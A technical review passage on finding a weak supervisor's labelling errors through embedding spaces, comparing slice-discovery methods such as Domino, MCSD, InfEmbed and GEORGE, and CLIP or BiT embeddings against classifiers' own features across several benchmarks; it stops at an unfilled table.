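Trained networks do develop such spaces. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones to report two properties at once. The easy property was the value of a particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet in the two directions of greatest variance, their embeddings formed two clusters that depended only on the easy property. Accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least the top four directions. Adding more easy properties pushed the hard one into directions of still lower variance.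 t-SNE maps did somewhat better with one easy property, but they also stopped showing the hard one when there were enough easy ones.

Easy properties tend to dominate partly because networks learn them earlier, and training on the hard property first narrowed the difference. But the easy property doesn't always dominate. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour, the easiest of the three, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, it was shape, the hardest. So the misleading cue a supervisor relies on may not dominate the geometry of its embeddings.

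Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs offers a way to measure the two kinds of failure separately. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the embeddings of four image classifiers to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a linear classifier on examples of both kinds and treated its remaining errors as missing information. They then restricted a standard distance-based detector to the most relevant directions in the embeddings. This raised the detector's AUC by more than 10 points on average, and for two of the four image classifiers it closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier.

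Those gains depended on having examples of the unfamiliar images. The directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others. Wrong labels aren't exactly analogous, since a supervisor can mislabel a perfectly familiar input, but finding the right direction still requires gold labels. With 200 gold inputs in 500 dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always fit the gold set perfectly, even if the errors are random, so only a test on other gold inputs shows whether the probe can predict errors. For language models, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) similarly finds that correct and incorrect answers form two simple clusters, but within a subspace chosen with the help of labels.

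A more capable model's embedding is guaranteed to carry at least as much information about the supervisor's errors only if the supervisor's embedding can be computed from it. If $\phi_{\text{weak}}(x) = g(\phi_{\text{strong}}(x))$ for some function $g$, then any error detector $h$ that works on the weak embedding also works on the strong one, as $h(g(\phi_{\text{strong}}(x)))$. Without such a $g$, each embedding may contain information about the errors that the other lacks. This does not settle whether a stronger student's embedding contains what a weak model cannot learn.

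Suppose an independent encoder registers the birds' species but not their background. Its space has one cluster of 500 waterbirds and another of 500 landbirds, each with 10% of the weak labels wrong. On its own, this space can't show which labels are wrong, and neither can the supervisor's. But every input in the pool comes with a weak label, which here reveals the background. Adding that label to the encoder's embedding splits each cluster into a part where all the labels are right and a part where they are all wrong. An encoder therefore needs to supply only the information missing from the weak label, not everything in the supervisor's embedding.

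This encoder would do badly in a test that clusters embeddings within each true class, because its embeddings of all 500 waterbirds would look alike. The supervisor's own space would split them perfectly. The test would therefore rank the supervisor's space, which reveals none of the errors in the pool, above this encoder's space, which can reveal all of them.

### Shortcuts

Most real classifiers represent more than the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds. A classifier trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the species had an accuracy of 38.4% on the worst combination of species and background. Its worst accuracy rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A classifier trained only on birds against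 grey reached 95.5%, so the first one had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

These classifiers had already learned from ImageNet, which may explain why they could recognise birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks that had not been pretrained. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and, below it, a picture from one of two classes that were harder to tell apart. During training, the digit always matched the label. On test images where the digit and lower picture disagreed, the networks were always wrong. Yet for two of the three harder pairs, a linear classifier trained on the networks' features could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy. The exception was cars and trucks, but the classifier could identify these too if the digit was misleading in 1% of the training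 images. Consistent with this, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) attributes most of the benefit of a popular method for improving the worst group's accuracy to better weighting in the last layer, not to better features.

In these cases the supervisor's own space contains the information about its mistakes, but the geometry hides it. The space also has regions where most labels are wrong, but only because the last layer suits the pool badly. With two classes, if more than half of the labels in a region are wrong, a last layer that gave the opposite label there would make fewer mistakes. A supervisor with the best possible last layer for its embedding therefore has no such region. Its remaining errors can still be denser in some places than others, but swapping all the labels in a region would never reduce them.

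Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, show when a network fails to keep the true property. In their model, a two-layer linear network can predict the label from a true feature and from a misleading one. Each leaves some noise: $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ is the variance of the label that the true feature doesn't explain, which includes annotators' mistakes, and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ is the variance of the noise in the misleading feature. The training loss is lowest when the true feature gets a share

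$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the weight. If the true feature is four times as noisy, its share is only 20%. Retraining the last layer then has to amplify a faint signal, and it amplifies the misleading feature along with it. Waterbirds is an easy case, because its labels match the species exactly while the background is wrong 5% of the time.

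In experiments with images similar to those used by Kirichenko and colleagues, training helped when the true feature was the less noisy of the two. When the true feature was noisier, the trained network's features did worse than the pretrained features it started from. So if a supervisor was trained on poor labels, the original pretrained model's embeddings may be better for finding its mistakes than its own embeddings.

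### Neural collapse

Training can remove differences within a class even when no misleading cue is present. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after they classified essentially all their training images correctly. Across seven datasets and three types of network, the last-layer embeddings of each class drew together towards their mean. The class means spread out evenly, and the networks came to classify images by choosing the nearest mean. If this process, called neural collapse, were complete, an embedding would carry no information beyond the predicted label.

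Papyan and colleagues measured this on training images, while the pool consists of inputs the supervisor hasn't trained on. Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways collapse could extend to new inputs. In *strong* test collapse, every new input lands on the mean of its correct class, which would leave almost no mistakes to find. In *weak* test collapse, every new input lands on one of the class means, but possibly the wrong one. A mislabelled input would then be indistinguishable from a correctly labelled one, and the argument about identical embeddings would fully apply.

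Neither occurred in their experiments on five image datasets. Variation within classes became very small on most training sets but stayed substantial on every test set, although it shrank with more training data. Other researchers read *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) as showing that collapse does extend to new samples and even new classes. Hui and colleagues object that it doesn't show collapse for a training set of fixed size, which their definition requires. They also trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that its earlier layers collapsed less than its last one. This is a single preliminary experiment, but it suggests trying an earlier layer if the last one doesn't reveal the supervisor's mistakes.

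Partial collapse can still distort the geometry. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes some failures to detect unfamiliar images to the concentration of variance in a few directions, and proposes treating those directions separately from the rest. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports an especially severe loss of dimensions in classifiers trained on a single domain. Weak supervisors could have the same problem, since they may well be small models fine-tuned on one narrow task.

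The variation that survives collapse can be enough to recover classes that the labels merged. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet on the five labels until its embeddings of the training images collapsed. Then they mapped each pair's embeddings with t-SNE, split each map into two clusters, and trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings with the clusters as labels. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The two classes in a pair could separate even if the network was equally accurate on both, so a supervisor's own embeddings can reveal more than the bound on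 accuracy gaps guarantees.

But airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart. When Yang and colleagues used the natural groupings of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles within the vehicles, and crabs with lobsters within the invertebrates, though buses and trains stayed separate from the bicycles. They also found no such structure in VGG, an older type of network. Separating an error slice from correctly labelled inputs that look much like it is more like separating crabs from lobsters than airplanes from dogs.

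*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) tests which part of the remaining variation causes errors. The experiment measures each input's deviation from the centre of its true class, then rotates all the deviations within each class together. This preserves their sizes and the distances between them but breaks their alignment with the class centres. Accuracy rises from 85.5% to 100%, so the errors came from deviations that pointed along the class centres, not from the amount of variation.

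If such a deviation moves an input only part of the way to another class, the input ends up near the boundary, where the supervisor's low confidence marks it as suspect. If the deviation moves it all the way, the input ends up among inputs that truly belong to the other class. Without its true label, only its position in the remaining directions could distinguish it from them, and training leaves the least variance in those directions.

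## Do CLIP and other independent encoders beat a classifier's own features?

A classifier's own features can hide its mistakes. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how often this happens and whether another model's features reveal more. They kept Domino's mixture model fixed and changed only the embedding it searched. Domino was much better at finding known error slices with CLIP or BiT embeddings than with the classifiers' own features. This result is less certain to hold for a weak supervisor's errors, because the benchmark favors embeddings that group inputs by attributes people have named, and the classifiers were small networks with no pretraining.

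### One search rule, several embeddings

For each test, which they call a setting, Eyuboglu and colleagues altered a dataset so that a classifier trained on it would do badly on a slice they had chosen. For a rare slice, they cut a subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the label had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute. For a noisy-label slice, they mislabelled between 1% and 30% of a subclass. They counted a setting only if the trained classifier did at least 10 points worse on the slice. Domino then searched one set of labelled inputs, and they measured precision-at-10 on another.

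This gave 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used EEG recordings of brain activity. The image classifiers were ResNet-18s, fairly small networks trained from random weights for at most ten passes through their data. The EEG classifiers were a different type of convolutional network.

On photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own last-layer activations by nearly 15 points of precision-at-10. CLIP's lead over those activations was much smaller on correlation slices, which make up 520 of the 984 photograph settings, so its lead on the other settings must have been well above 15 points. If the lead was 5 points on correlation slices, a plain average of 15 implies about 26 on the rest. The pattern was similar on X-rays, where the classifier's own features came last on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive with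 the text-trained encoders on correlation slices.

A trained classifier may also have error slices that nobody has labelled, and a method that finds one gets no credit for it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests with simulated predictions. On photographs, the simulated classifier was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, with the outside errors placed at random. On X-rays and EEG, it was right 80% of the time outside the slice.

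| Data | Predictions | Encoder trained with text | Best alternative | Own features in the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | trained classifiers | CLIP, level with BiT | BiT | yes, nearly 15 points behind |
| Photographs | simulated | CLIP, 0.570 | BiT, about 0.48 | no |
| Chest X-rays | simulated | ConVIRT, 0.765 | BiT, 0.695 | no |
| EEG | simulated | EEG encoder trained with reports, 0.697 | seizure classifier, 0.532 | no |

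ConVIRT learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. A simulated classifier has no activations, so the exact scores in the table can't be used to judge a classifier's own features. The seizure classifier in the last row is a real network, but it did not make the errors that Domino was looking for.

The simulated predictions depend only on the true label, whether the input is in the slice, and chance, so these tests measure how well each space separates the attribute that defines the slice. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights scored about 0.34 on photographs, so a score of 0.57 is less impressive than it looks.

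Text-trained embeddings beat embeddings from a single type of data by 7 points on simulated X-ray predictions, but the lead disappeared with trained photograph classifiers. The summary in Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* overstates this lead as at least 9 points. Domino also missed more than 60% of the slices, so even the best embedding in these tests was far from reliable.

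### Why correlation slices are different

A correlation slice consists of the inputs where the label and the misleading attribute disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain or the birds on the wrong background. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a classifier that relies on an attribute will probably represent it in its activations. Domino also receives the true label, so it has both the attribute and the label, which together define the slice. A classifier is less likely to represent a rare or mislabelled subclass, because its training task doesn't distinguish that subclass from the rest of its class.

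On correlation slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model even lost to a baseline that uses no embedding. The baseline returns the cells of the confusion matrix as its groups, for example all the false negatives. Suppose a slice makes up a share $p$ of its true class, and the classifier's error rate is $e_S$ inside the slice and $e_0$ in the rest of the class. The share of the class's errors that belong to the slice is then

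$$P(S \mid \text{error}) = \frac{p\,e_S}{p\,e_S + (1-p)\,e_0}$$

With $e_S = 50\%$ and $e_0 = 5\%$, a slice with 10% of the class accounts for 53% of the class's errors, but a slice with 1% accounts for only 9%. If the label and the attribute are each evenly split, a correlation of 0.8 puts 10% of each class in the slice, and a weaker correlation puts more there. Rare slices contain between 1% and 10% of their class. So the errors alone often approximate a correlation slice fairly well, while a rare slice can be a small share of the errors.

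This weakens the case for the classifier's own features, even on correlation slices. Someone with an unlabelled pool can't compute the confusion matrix, or combine the classifier's features with the true label as Domino does. These tests also used true labels with the independent encoders, so we don't know how large the encoders' lead would be without those labels.

The smaller gap might instead depend on the kind of photograph. Yu and colleagues note that in the publicly released photograph settings, all the correlation slices come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and all the others come from ImageNet. But the X-ray settings all come from one collection and show the same pattern, so the type of slice is the better explanation.

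### Does the benchmark favour encoders trained on text?

Every slice in the benchmark has a name taken from CelebA's 40 attributes, ImageNet's classes, the 14 conditions recorded for the chest X-rays, or similar annotations. CLIP learned from 400 million images with text, and people tend to write about attributes they have names for. CLIP's space therefore probably groups images by such attributes better than a space learned without text.

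The overlap is closer in the medical tests. ConVIRT learned from the reports of 70% of the patients in the X-ray collection, and the collection's condition labels were extracted from reports. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' EEG examples, the slice is young patients, and the neurologists' reports mention age. These encoders were trained on text that stated the attribute they were later tested on, though for other patients. This makes them a good choice when errors are related to something the reports mention, but these tests don't show how well they would do otherwise.

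A classifier's errors can cluster in a group that no annotated attribute describes. Yu and colleagues' hair-colour classifier was right on 98.2% of the CelebA photographs of people who weren't blond, but MCSD found a group where it was right on only 75.7%. The group was mostly women with a vintage, 20th-century look. CelebA has no attribute for that look, so a benchmark built from its attributes could not include this slice. MCSD found the slice in CLIP's embedding space, which shows that an encoder trained on text can also reveal slices that such a benchmark leaves out.

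The tie between CLIP and BiT suggests that text isn't essential. The tests were sensitive enough to show CLIP's lead of nearly 15 points over the classifiers' own features, so they should have shown a 9-point lead over BiT if CLIP had kept it. The obvious difference between these two encoders and the classifiers is broad pretraining. But BiT may have been taught the same distinctions that the benchmark tests, because the public BiT models learned from ImageNet's class labels and the rare and noisy-label slices are ImageNet subclasses.

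Another experiment by Yu and colleagues avoids both problems, because it requires no named slice and hair colour is not an ImageNet class. They ran MCSD on the hair-colour classifier with three encoders and measured the classifier's accuracy on new photographs that fell in the discovered slice.

| Encoder | Accuracy in slice, blond | Accuracy in slice, not blond |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 version | 33.8% | 75.7% |
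| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 29.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| All photographs | 76.4% | 98.2% |

The encoder trained without text found about as many errors as CLIP among blond people and more among the others. This comparison used only one dataset and didn't include the classifier's own features, but accuracy inside the slice is more relevant to weak labels than precision-at-10. Precision-at-10 counts inputs in the named slice even if the classifier got them right. A space that led to ten wrong labels with some other property in common would score zero.

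This scoring may penalize a classifier's own features the most, because they reflect what the classifier has learned, including failures unrelated to the induced slice. In the public settings, Yu and colleagues also found predefined "error slices" on which the classifier did better than its average, and they kept only the worst slice in each setting. If such slices counted in Eyuboglu and colleagues' averages, a space could get credit for grouping inputs on which the classifier did not make unusually many errors.

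*CB-SLICE* provides some evidence that a model's own space can do well once it represents the named attributes. The experiments use concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts. Clustering the errors by these concept scores gave a precision-at-10 of 0.78 or 0.83 on Waterbirds, depending on how the model was trained, against 0.72 and 0.62 for Domino. On CelebA the scores were 0.92 and 0.84, against 0.63 and 0.64. CB-SLICE also uses a different search rule, looks only at misclassified inputs and needs concept labels, so the gap can't be attributed to the space alone. Still, CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers may come more from the attributes it represents than from its independence.

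The same experiments included ordinary classifiers. For these, Domino with CLIP scored higher than GEORGE with the classifier's own features, by 0.53 to 0.34 on Waterbirds and by 0.75 to 0.64 on photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Both datasets have correlation slices, so CLIP's lead doesn't always disappear on such slices, although the two methods again use different search rules.

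The classifiers are the main reason to doubt that these results apply to weak-to-strong training. Eyuboglu and colleagues' ResNet-18s were trained only on one narrow, deliberately damaged dataset, while the weak supervisors of Burns and colleagues were pretrained language models that had broad features before fine-tuning. Some of the 15-point gap must come from pretraining, and a pretrained supervisor would already have part of that advantage. Each setting also centres on one induced slice, while a real supervisor probably has many.

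### Later results on the same benchmark

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 public settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, all with photographs, including 520 correlation slices, 118 rare slices and 248 noisy-label slices. The scores are precision-at-10.

| Method | Embedding | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | CLIP | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 |
| Spotlight | CLIP | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 |
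| Domino | CLIP | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MCSD | CLIP | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 |

According to Yu and colleagues' appendix, CLIP supplied the image embeddings for all the methods in their main experiments, so the table compares search rules within CLIP's space. The low scores of PlaneSpot and Spotlight therefore aren't evidence against a classifier's own features, although both methods normally search that space. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) makes clear that PlaneSpot was not designed for CLIP embeddings. MCSD's lead of 9 to 11 points over Domino comes from its search rule and isn't much smaller than CLIP's lead over own features in the original experiment, so the choice of search rule can matter nearly as much as the choice of space.

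*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. Its method, InfEmbed, uses only the classifier under study, and it beat Domino with CLIP or its medical equivalents in eight of the nine combinations of data and slice type. On photographs, InfEmbed's precision-at-10 was 0.65 against Domino's 0.40 on rare slices, 0.55 against 0.45 on correlation slices, and 0.67 against 0.60 on noisy-label slices. Domino led only on noisy-label slices in EEG recordings, by 0.90 to 0.81.

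InfEmbed represents each input by the way the training data influenced the classifier's loss on it. It estimates this from the gradient of the loss, which is the change in the classifier's weights that would most quickly alter the loss on that input. It then groups inputs with similar gradients by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If one considers only the last layer and leaves out a rescaling step, the similarity of two inputs is

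$$\big[(y - p)\cdot(y' - p')\big]\;\big[\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')\big]$$

Here $y$ is the true label as a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. The second factor is the similarity between the two inputs in the classifier's own features. The first factor gives this similarity more weight when the classifier is wrong about both inputs in the same way.

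Suppose there are two classes and the classifier always gives its chosen class a probability of 90%. Then $y - p$ is $(0.9, -0.9)$ for an input wrongly labelled as the first class and $(0.1, -0.1)$ for one correctly labelled as the first class. The first factor is 1.62 for two mislabelled inputs with this label and 0.02 for two correctly labelled ones, so the errors stand out even if the features alone would place them among correctly labelled inputs.

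InfEmbed changes both the embedding and the search rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding. But it shows that a classifier's own features can be competitive on this benchmark if they are combined with the classifier's errors in the right way.

But the unlabelled pool has no $y$. Substituting the weak label would give the mislabelled input above $(-0.1, 0.1)$, the same as a correctly labelled input of the second class, so the first factor would no longer separate wrong labels from right ones. One could run InfEmbed on the gold set and then train a small classifier to recognise members of the discovered slices from an ordinary embedding, much as Yu and colleagues do for MCSD, but one would again have to choose an embedding.

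Wang and colleagues also object to relying on external encoders at all, since a task may be very different from anything CLIP was trained on, or may involve audio or graphs. Eyuboglu and colleagues partly agree. They expect CLIP to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so they trained their own encoders for the medical data. One of these, for X-rays, needed 89,651 pairs of images and reports.

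### Attributes in place of embeddings

Some recent methods describe each input in words instead of clustering. *HiBug2* does this on the grounds that CLIP's space is entangled, meaning that many properties affect the same distances, so its clusters may not follow the property that matters for the task. HiBug2 uses a multimodal GPT model to compare pairs of images and suggest attributes on which they differ, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The model then tags every image, for example as "background clutter: high". A search algorithm reports the combinations of tags that cover at least ten images and have performance at least 20 points below average.

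Tags are useful when labels are weak because they depend only on the input, so a slice such as "white object, cluttered background" can be found in the unlabelled pool without any true labels. The attributes also act as a new space with named axes, supplied by a model that is neither the supervisor nor the student.

In direct comparisons, tags haven't consistently beaten CLIP. In the *CB-SLICE* experiments with ordinary classifiers, HiBug2, which uses tags, scored 0.25 on Waterbirds and 0.40 on the cats and dogs, well below the 0.53 and 0.75 of Domino, which uses CLIP. The two were level on CelebA. Tags do badly if the property behind the errors isn't on the tag list or is a relation between things.

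*GH-ESD* tries to fix this by using whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes the phrases from general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then judges how well each phrase fits each object, and GH-ESD keeps a phrase if errors become more common as the fit improves. On a new benchmark for object detectors, its precision-at-10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for FACTS, a method that searches CLIP's space. FACTS was at a disadvantage because it had to treat each image as one unit, even when the detector had missed only one of several objects.

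One of GH-ESD's smaller experiments changes only the model that matches phrases to images. On a set of photographs with strong misleading cues, precision-at-10 was 0.51 with SigLIP (an encoder similar to CLIP), 0.69 with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.71 with GPT-4o. Distances in an embedding space evidently missed distinctions that a larger model could make when asked directly. SigLIP was much faster, though, taking 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images compared with 10 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL.

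The objection about named slices applies even more strongly to these methods. Three researchers defined the slices in the detector benchmark by writing down phrases like those GH-ESD produces, so errors that no one could put into words could not become a slice. The researchers did start from the detectors' actual errors, which is better than choosing an attribute first and then damaging the data.

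Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *GH-ESD* lists Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds as 1.00, a figure taken from earlier papers, while *CB-SLICE* reports 0.53. One likely cause is that *CB-SLICE* draws its validation images from the training data, where birds on the wrong background are rare. It does this because the official validation set lacks the misleading correlation between bird and background. A gold set drawn at random from a supervisor's pool would also contain few examples of a rare slice, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how Domino would perform with such a set.

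An independent model can also do poorly on the same inputs as the model under study. HiBug2 compared the worst slices of several models for the same task. Among three image classifiers, including CLIP, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by only 31%. Among four object detectors the overlap was 86%, probably because small or hidden objects are hard for any detector. A shared weakness makes independence a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the encoder's space fails to group the difficult inputs.

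With a small gold set, testing more candidate slices produces more false error slices. On the detector benchmark, HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags and GH-ESD returned 102 phrases. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a random 10% of its inputs, and each candidate slice contains ten gold inputs. The supervisor then has a 7% chance of mislabeling at least three of the ten in any given slice, which would put its accuracy there at least 20 points below average. About 257 of the 3,666 combinations would look like error slices by luck, compared with about seven of the 102 phrases.

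## Why does the ranking reverse on other data?

CLIP and BiT beat a classifier's own features by nearly 15 points, but that result comes from a single benchmark. In another experiment, the classifier's own features beat BiT on three of four datasets, and in a third they beat CLIP on synthetic images. The most likely reason is that the classifiers had learned different things. A classifier's own embedding space can reveal its mistakes if the classifier recognises the kind of input it gets wrong. If it never learned the property that distinguishes those inputs, embeddings from another model that captures the property are needed.

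### BiT embeddings in GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to improve a classifier's accuracy on the groups it handles worst. GEORGE clusters the inputs in each true class, then trains a new classifier to reduce the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss. This helps more when the clusters match those groups more closely. Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image datasets, with the classifier's own features and with BiT embeddings.

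The CelebA task was to tell blond people from others. Men make up 6% of the blond people, and the original classifier classified only 40.3% of these men correctly. In the table, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster made up of blond men, and recall is the share of all blond men who are in that cluster.

| Source of the groups | Precision | Recall | Worst-group accuracy after retraining |
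|---|---|---|---|
| Own features | 0.14 | 0.88 | 53.7% |
| BiT | 0.93 | 0.68 | 87.3% |
| True group labels | n/a | n/a | 89.3% |

The cluster from the classifier's own features contained most of the blond men, but it included about 38% of all blond people. BiT's cluster contained about 4% of all blond people, and nearly all of them were men.

However, GEORGE used a different clustering method for each embedding. For the classifier's own features, it fitted a Gaussian mixture to a single number, the component at right angles to the decision boundary. For BiT, it ran k-means on all 2,048 dimensions. The classifier's other dimensions may have separated men from women quite well, but GEORGE didn't use them.

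BiT's success doesn't carry over directly to weak labels either, because GEORGE searched among people already known to be blond. According to *CB-SLICE*, the CelebA training set has 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men. Suppose a supervisor labels 60% of the blond men "not blond" and labels the other men correctly. Then only 1.2% of the men it labels "not blond" are mislabelled, compared with the original classifier's overall error rate of 4.3%. An embedding that showed only a person's sex would make these men's labels look more reliable than average. To reveal the errors, it would have to show hair colour too, and GEORGE's test doesn't show whether BiT's clusters would still separate out blond men when people who aren't blond are included.

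On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the classifier's own features, both in finding the groups and in accuracy after retraining. One dataset consisted of handwritten digits, which the classifier had to sort into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Sohoni and colleagues had removed 95% of the 8s, so that 8s made up 1.2% of the 5-to-9 class. In 80% of runs, clustering the classifier's own features produced a cluster in which at least 54% of the digits were 8s. Clustering BiT's features never separated the 8s into their own cluster.

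Another dataset contained photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions were photographed with a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The classifier's own features separated these images from the rest almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, clustering these features also produced a group in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy. This group was harder to classify, and Sohoni and colleagues had not marked it in advance.

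The remaining dataset, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence for the classifier's own features. The clusters that best matched the birds on the wrong background had a precision of only 0.19 for waterbirds and 0.33 for landbirds. GEORGE again used the single number, which without true labels measures only the classifier's confidence. On the digits and lesions, GEORGE clustered a UMAP projection of the full features, so those results are better evidence about the embedding space.

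Except on the digits, these classifiers were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. On the lesions, the classifier's features therefore came from both broad pretraining and training on the task, while BiT's came only from broad pretraining. A pretrained weak supervisor is more like these classifiers than like the randomly initialized ResNet-18s that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained.

### One algorithm, two spaces

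The clearest reversal comes from SpotCheck, a program that Plumb and colleagues wrote to test slice discovery methods. It generates pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains a ResNet-18 to detect whether a picture contains a square. Each of the 100 configurations varies six to eight features of the pictures, such as the colour of the square or whether the background is speckled. Each configuration has one to three slices, defined by combinations of five to seven features. Plumb and colleagues created the slices by giving every training picture in them the wrong label. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the slices and almost always wrong inside them, which leaves little room for other, unknown slices.

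With CLIP, Domino had a discovery rate of 0.64 and a false discovery rate of 0.07. With the classifier's last-layer activations, the same algorithm had rates of 0.80 and 0.02. The standard errors on the discovery rates are 0.04 and 0.03, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the test gives the classifier's own features a large advantage. Plumb and colleagues ran every method only on pictures that contain a square, and the classifier predicts "no square" for nearly all of the pictures in a slice and almost none of the others. The bound on accuracy gaps then implies that the slices and the other pictures can hardly overlap in the classifier's space, so the search only has to tell a few slices apart. This separation isn't guaranteed in CLIP's space.

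CLIP's task was also unusually fine-grained. A slice that requires a square and four other features, each present half the time, contains one in 16 of the pictures with squares, and a slice that requires six other features contains one in 64. Two slices in the same configuration may differ in as few as two features. The particular features involved mattered less for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which search the classifier's own space, than for Domino and Barlow, which search another model's space.

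SpotCheck doesn't show what would happen on an unlabelled pool, which would also contain pictures without squares. The classifier gives those pictures the same label as the pictures in the slices, and its features could place the two kinds together.

### COCO and OpenImages

Plumb and colleagues repeated the comparison of methods on photographs from COCO, a large collection with labels for the objects in each picture. The classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the slices were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. As in SpotCheck, the training labels in each slice were wrong. Plumb and colleagues dropped 25 of 90 cases because the classifier still didn't learn all the intended mistakes. A smaller experiment used classifiers that told birds from other animals in OpenImages, another large collection. Each slice was a kind of bird, such as chickens.

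| Method | Embedding | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | own features | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | own features | 0.80 | not run | not run |
| Spotlight | own features | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | adversarially trained classifier | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

These discovery rates are comparable only within a column, because the thresholds get more lenient from left to right. The two Domino rows differ only in the embedding, while all the other comparisons also change the search algorithm.

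On COCO, methods that search the classifier's own features came first and third, so the search rule clearly made a large difference. PlaneSpot fell below Domino when PCA replaced its usual map. Domino trailed Spotlight on synthetic images but beat it on COCO's photographs. Plumb and colleagues suspect that CLIP partly explains this, since COCO looks more like the pictures CLIP learned from. That is plausible, but they ran Domino with the classifier's own features only on SpotCheck, not on COCO. On OpenImages, the top three methods are within about one standard error of each other.

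The number of slices also affected the ranking. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a COCO classifier had one broad slice, such as zebras, but PlaneSpot did better when the classifier had two or three. Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark has one induced slice per setting, so it may overstate how well Domino would do on a weak supervisor with several.

### Possible explanations

An encoder might do badly on data unlike anything in its pretraining, but that can't be the whole explanation for the reversal. Own features did best on coloured shapes, handwritten digits and close-ups of skin lesions, which all differ from typical photographs on the web. Chest X-rays differ from them too, yet Eyuboglu and colleagues found that own features ranked last there on rare and noisy-label slices, behind even BiT and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

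Sohoni and colleagues suggest that on some tasks, only a classifier trained for the task learns the details that matter. To sort digits by value, a network has to learn to tell an 8 from a 5, whereas a general encoder may represent all handwritten digits similarly. Sex is a conspicuous attribute of a face but has little to do with hair colour, so a general encoder is more likely to represent it than a hair-colour classifier is. This explanation fits the results on CelebA and the digits, but it fits Waterbirds less well, because land and water are conspicuous too and BiT still did worse there.

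On SpotCheck, the wrong training labels may also have taught the classifier to recognise the slices. A classifier that has learned to detect squares can reproduce a wrong label only if it also detects that the picture belongs to a mislabelled slice.

We can estimate how much a classifier gains by noticing. Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of its class, a share $\alpha$ of the group's training labels is wrong, and the classifier otherwise identifies the class perfectly. If it can't distinguish the group, the lowest average loss it can reach on the class is $H(p\alpha)$, where $H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$. If it can, the lowest loss is $p\,H(\alpha)$. Recognising the group therefore saves

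$$H(p\alpha) - p\,H(\alpha)$$

The table below shows the savings for a group that makes up 10% of its class. The last column comes from a separate set of 50 configurations and shows how often Plumb and colleagues managed to create the intended slices at each rate of wrong labels.

| Wrong labels in the group | Loss saved by recognising it | Slices created |
|---|---|---|
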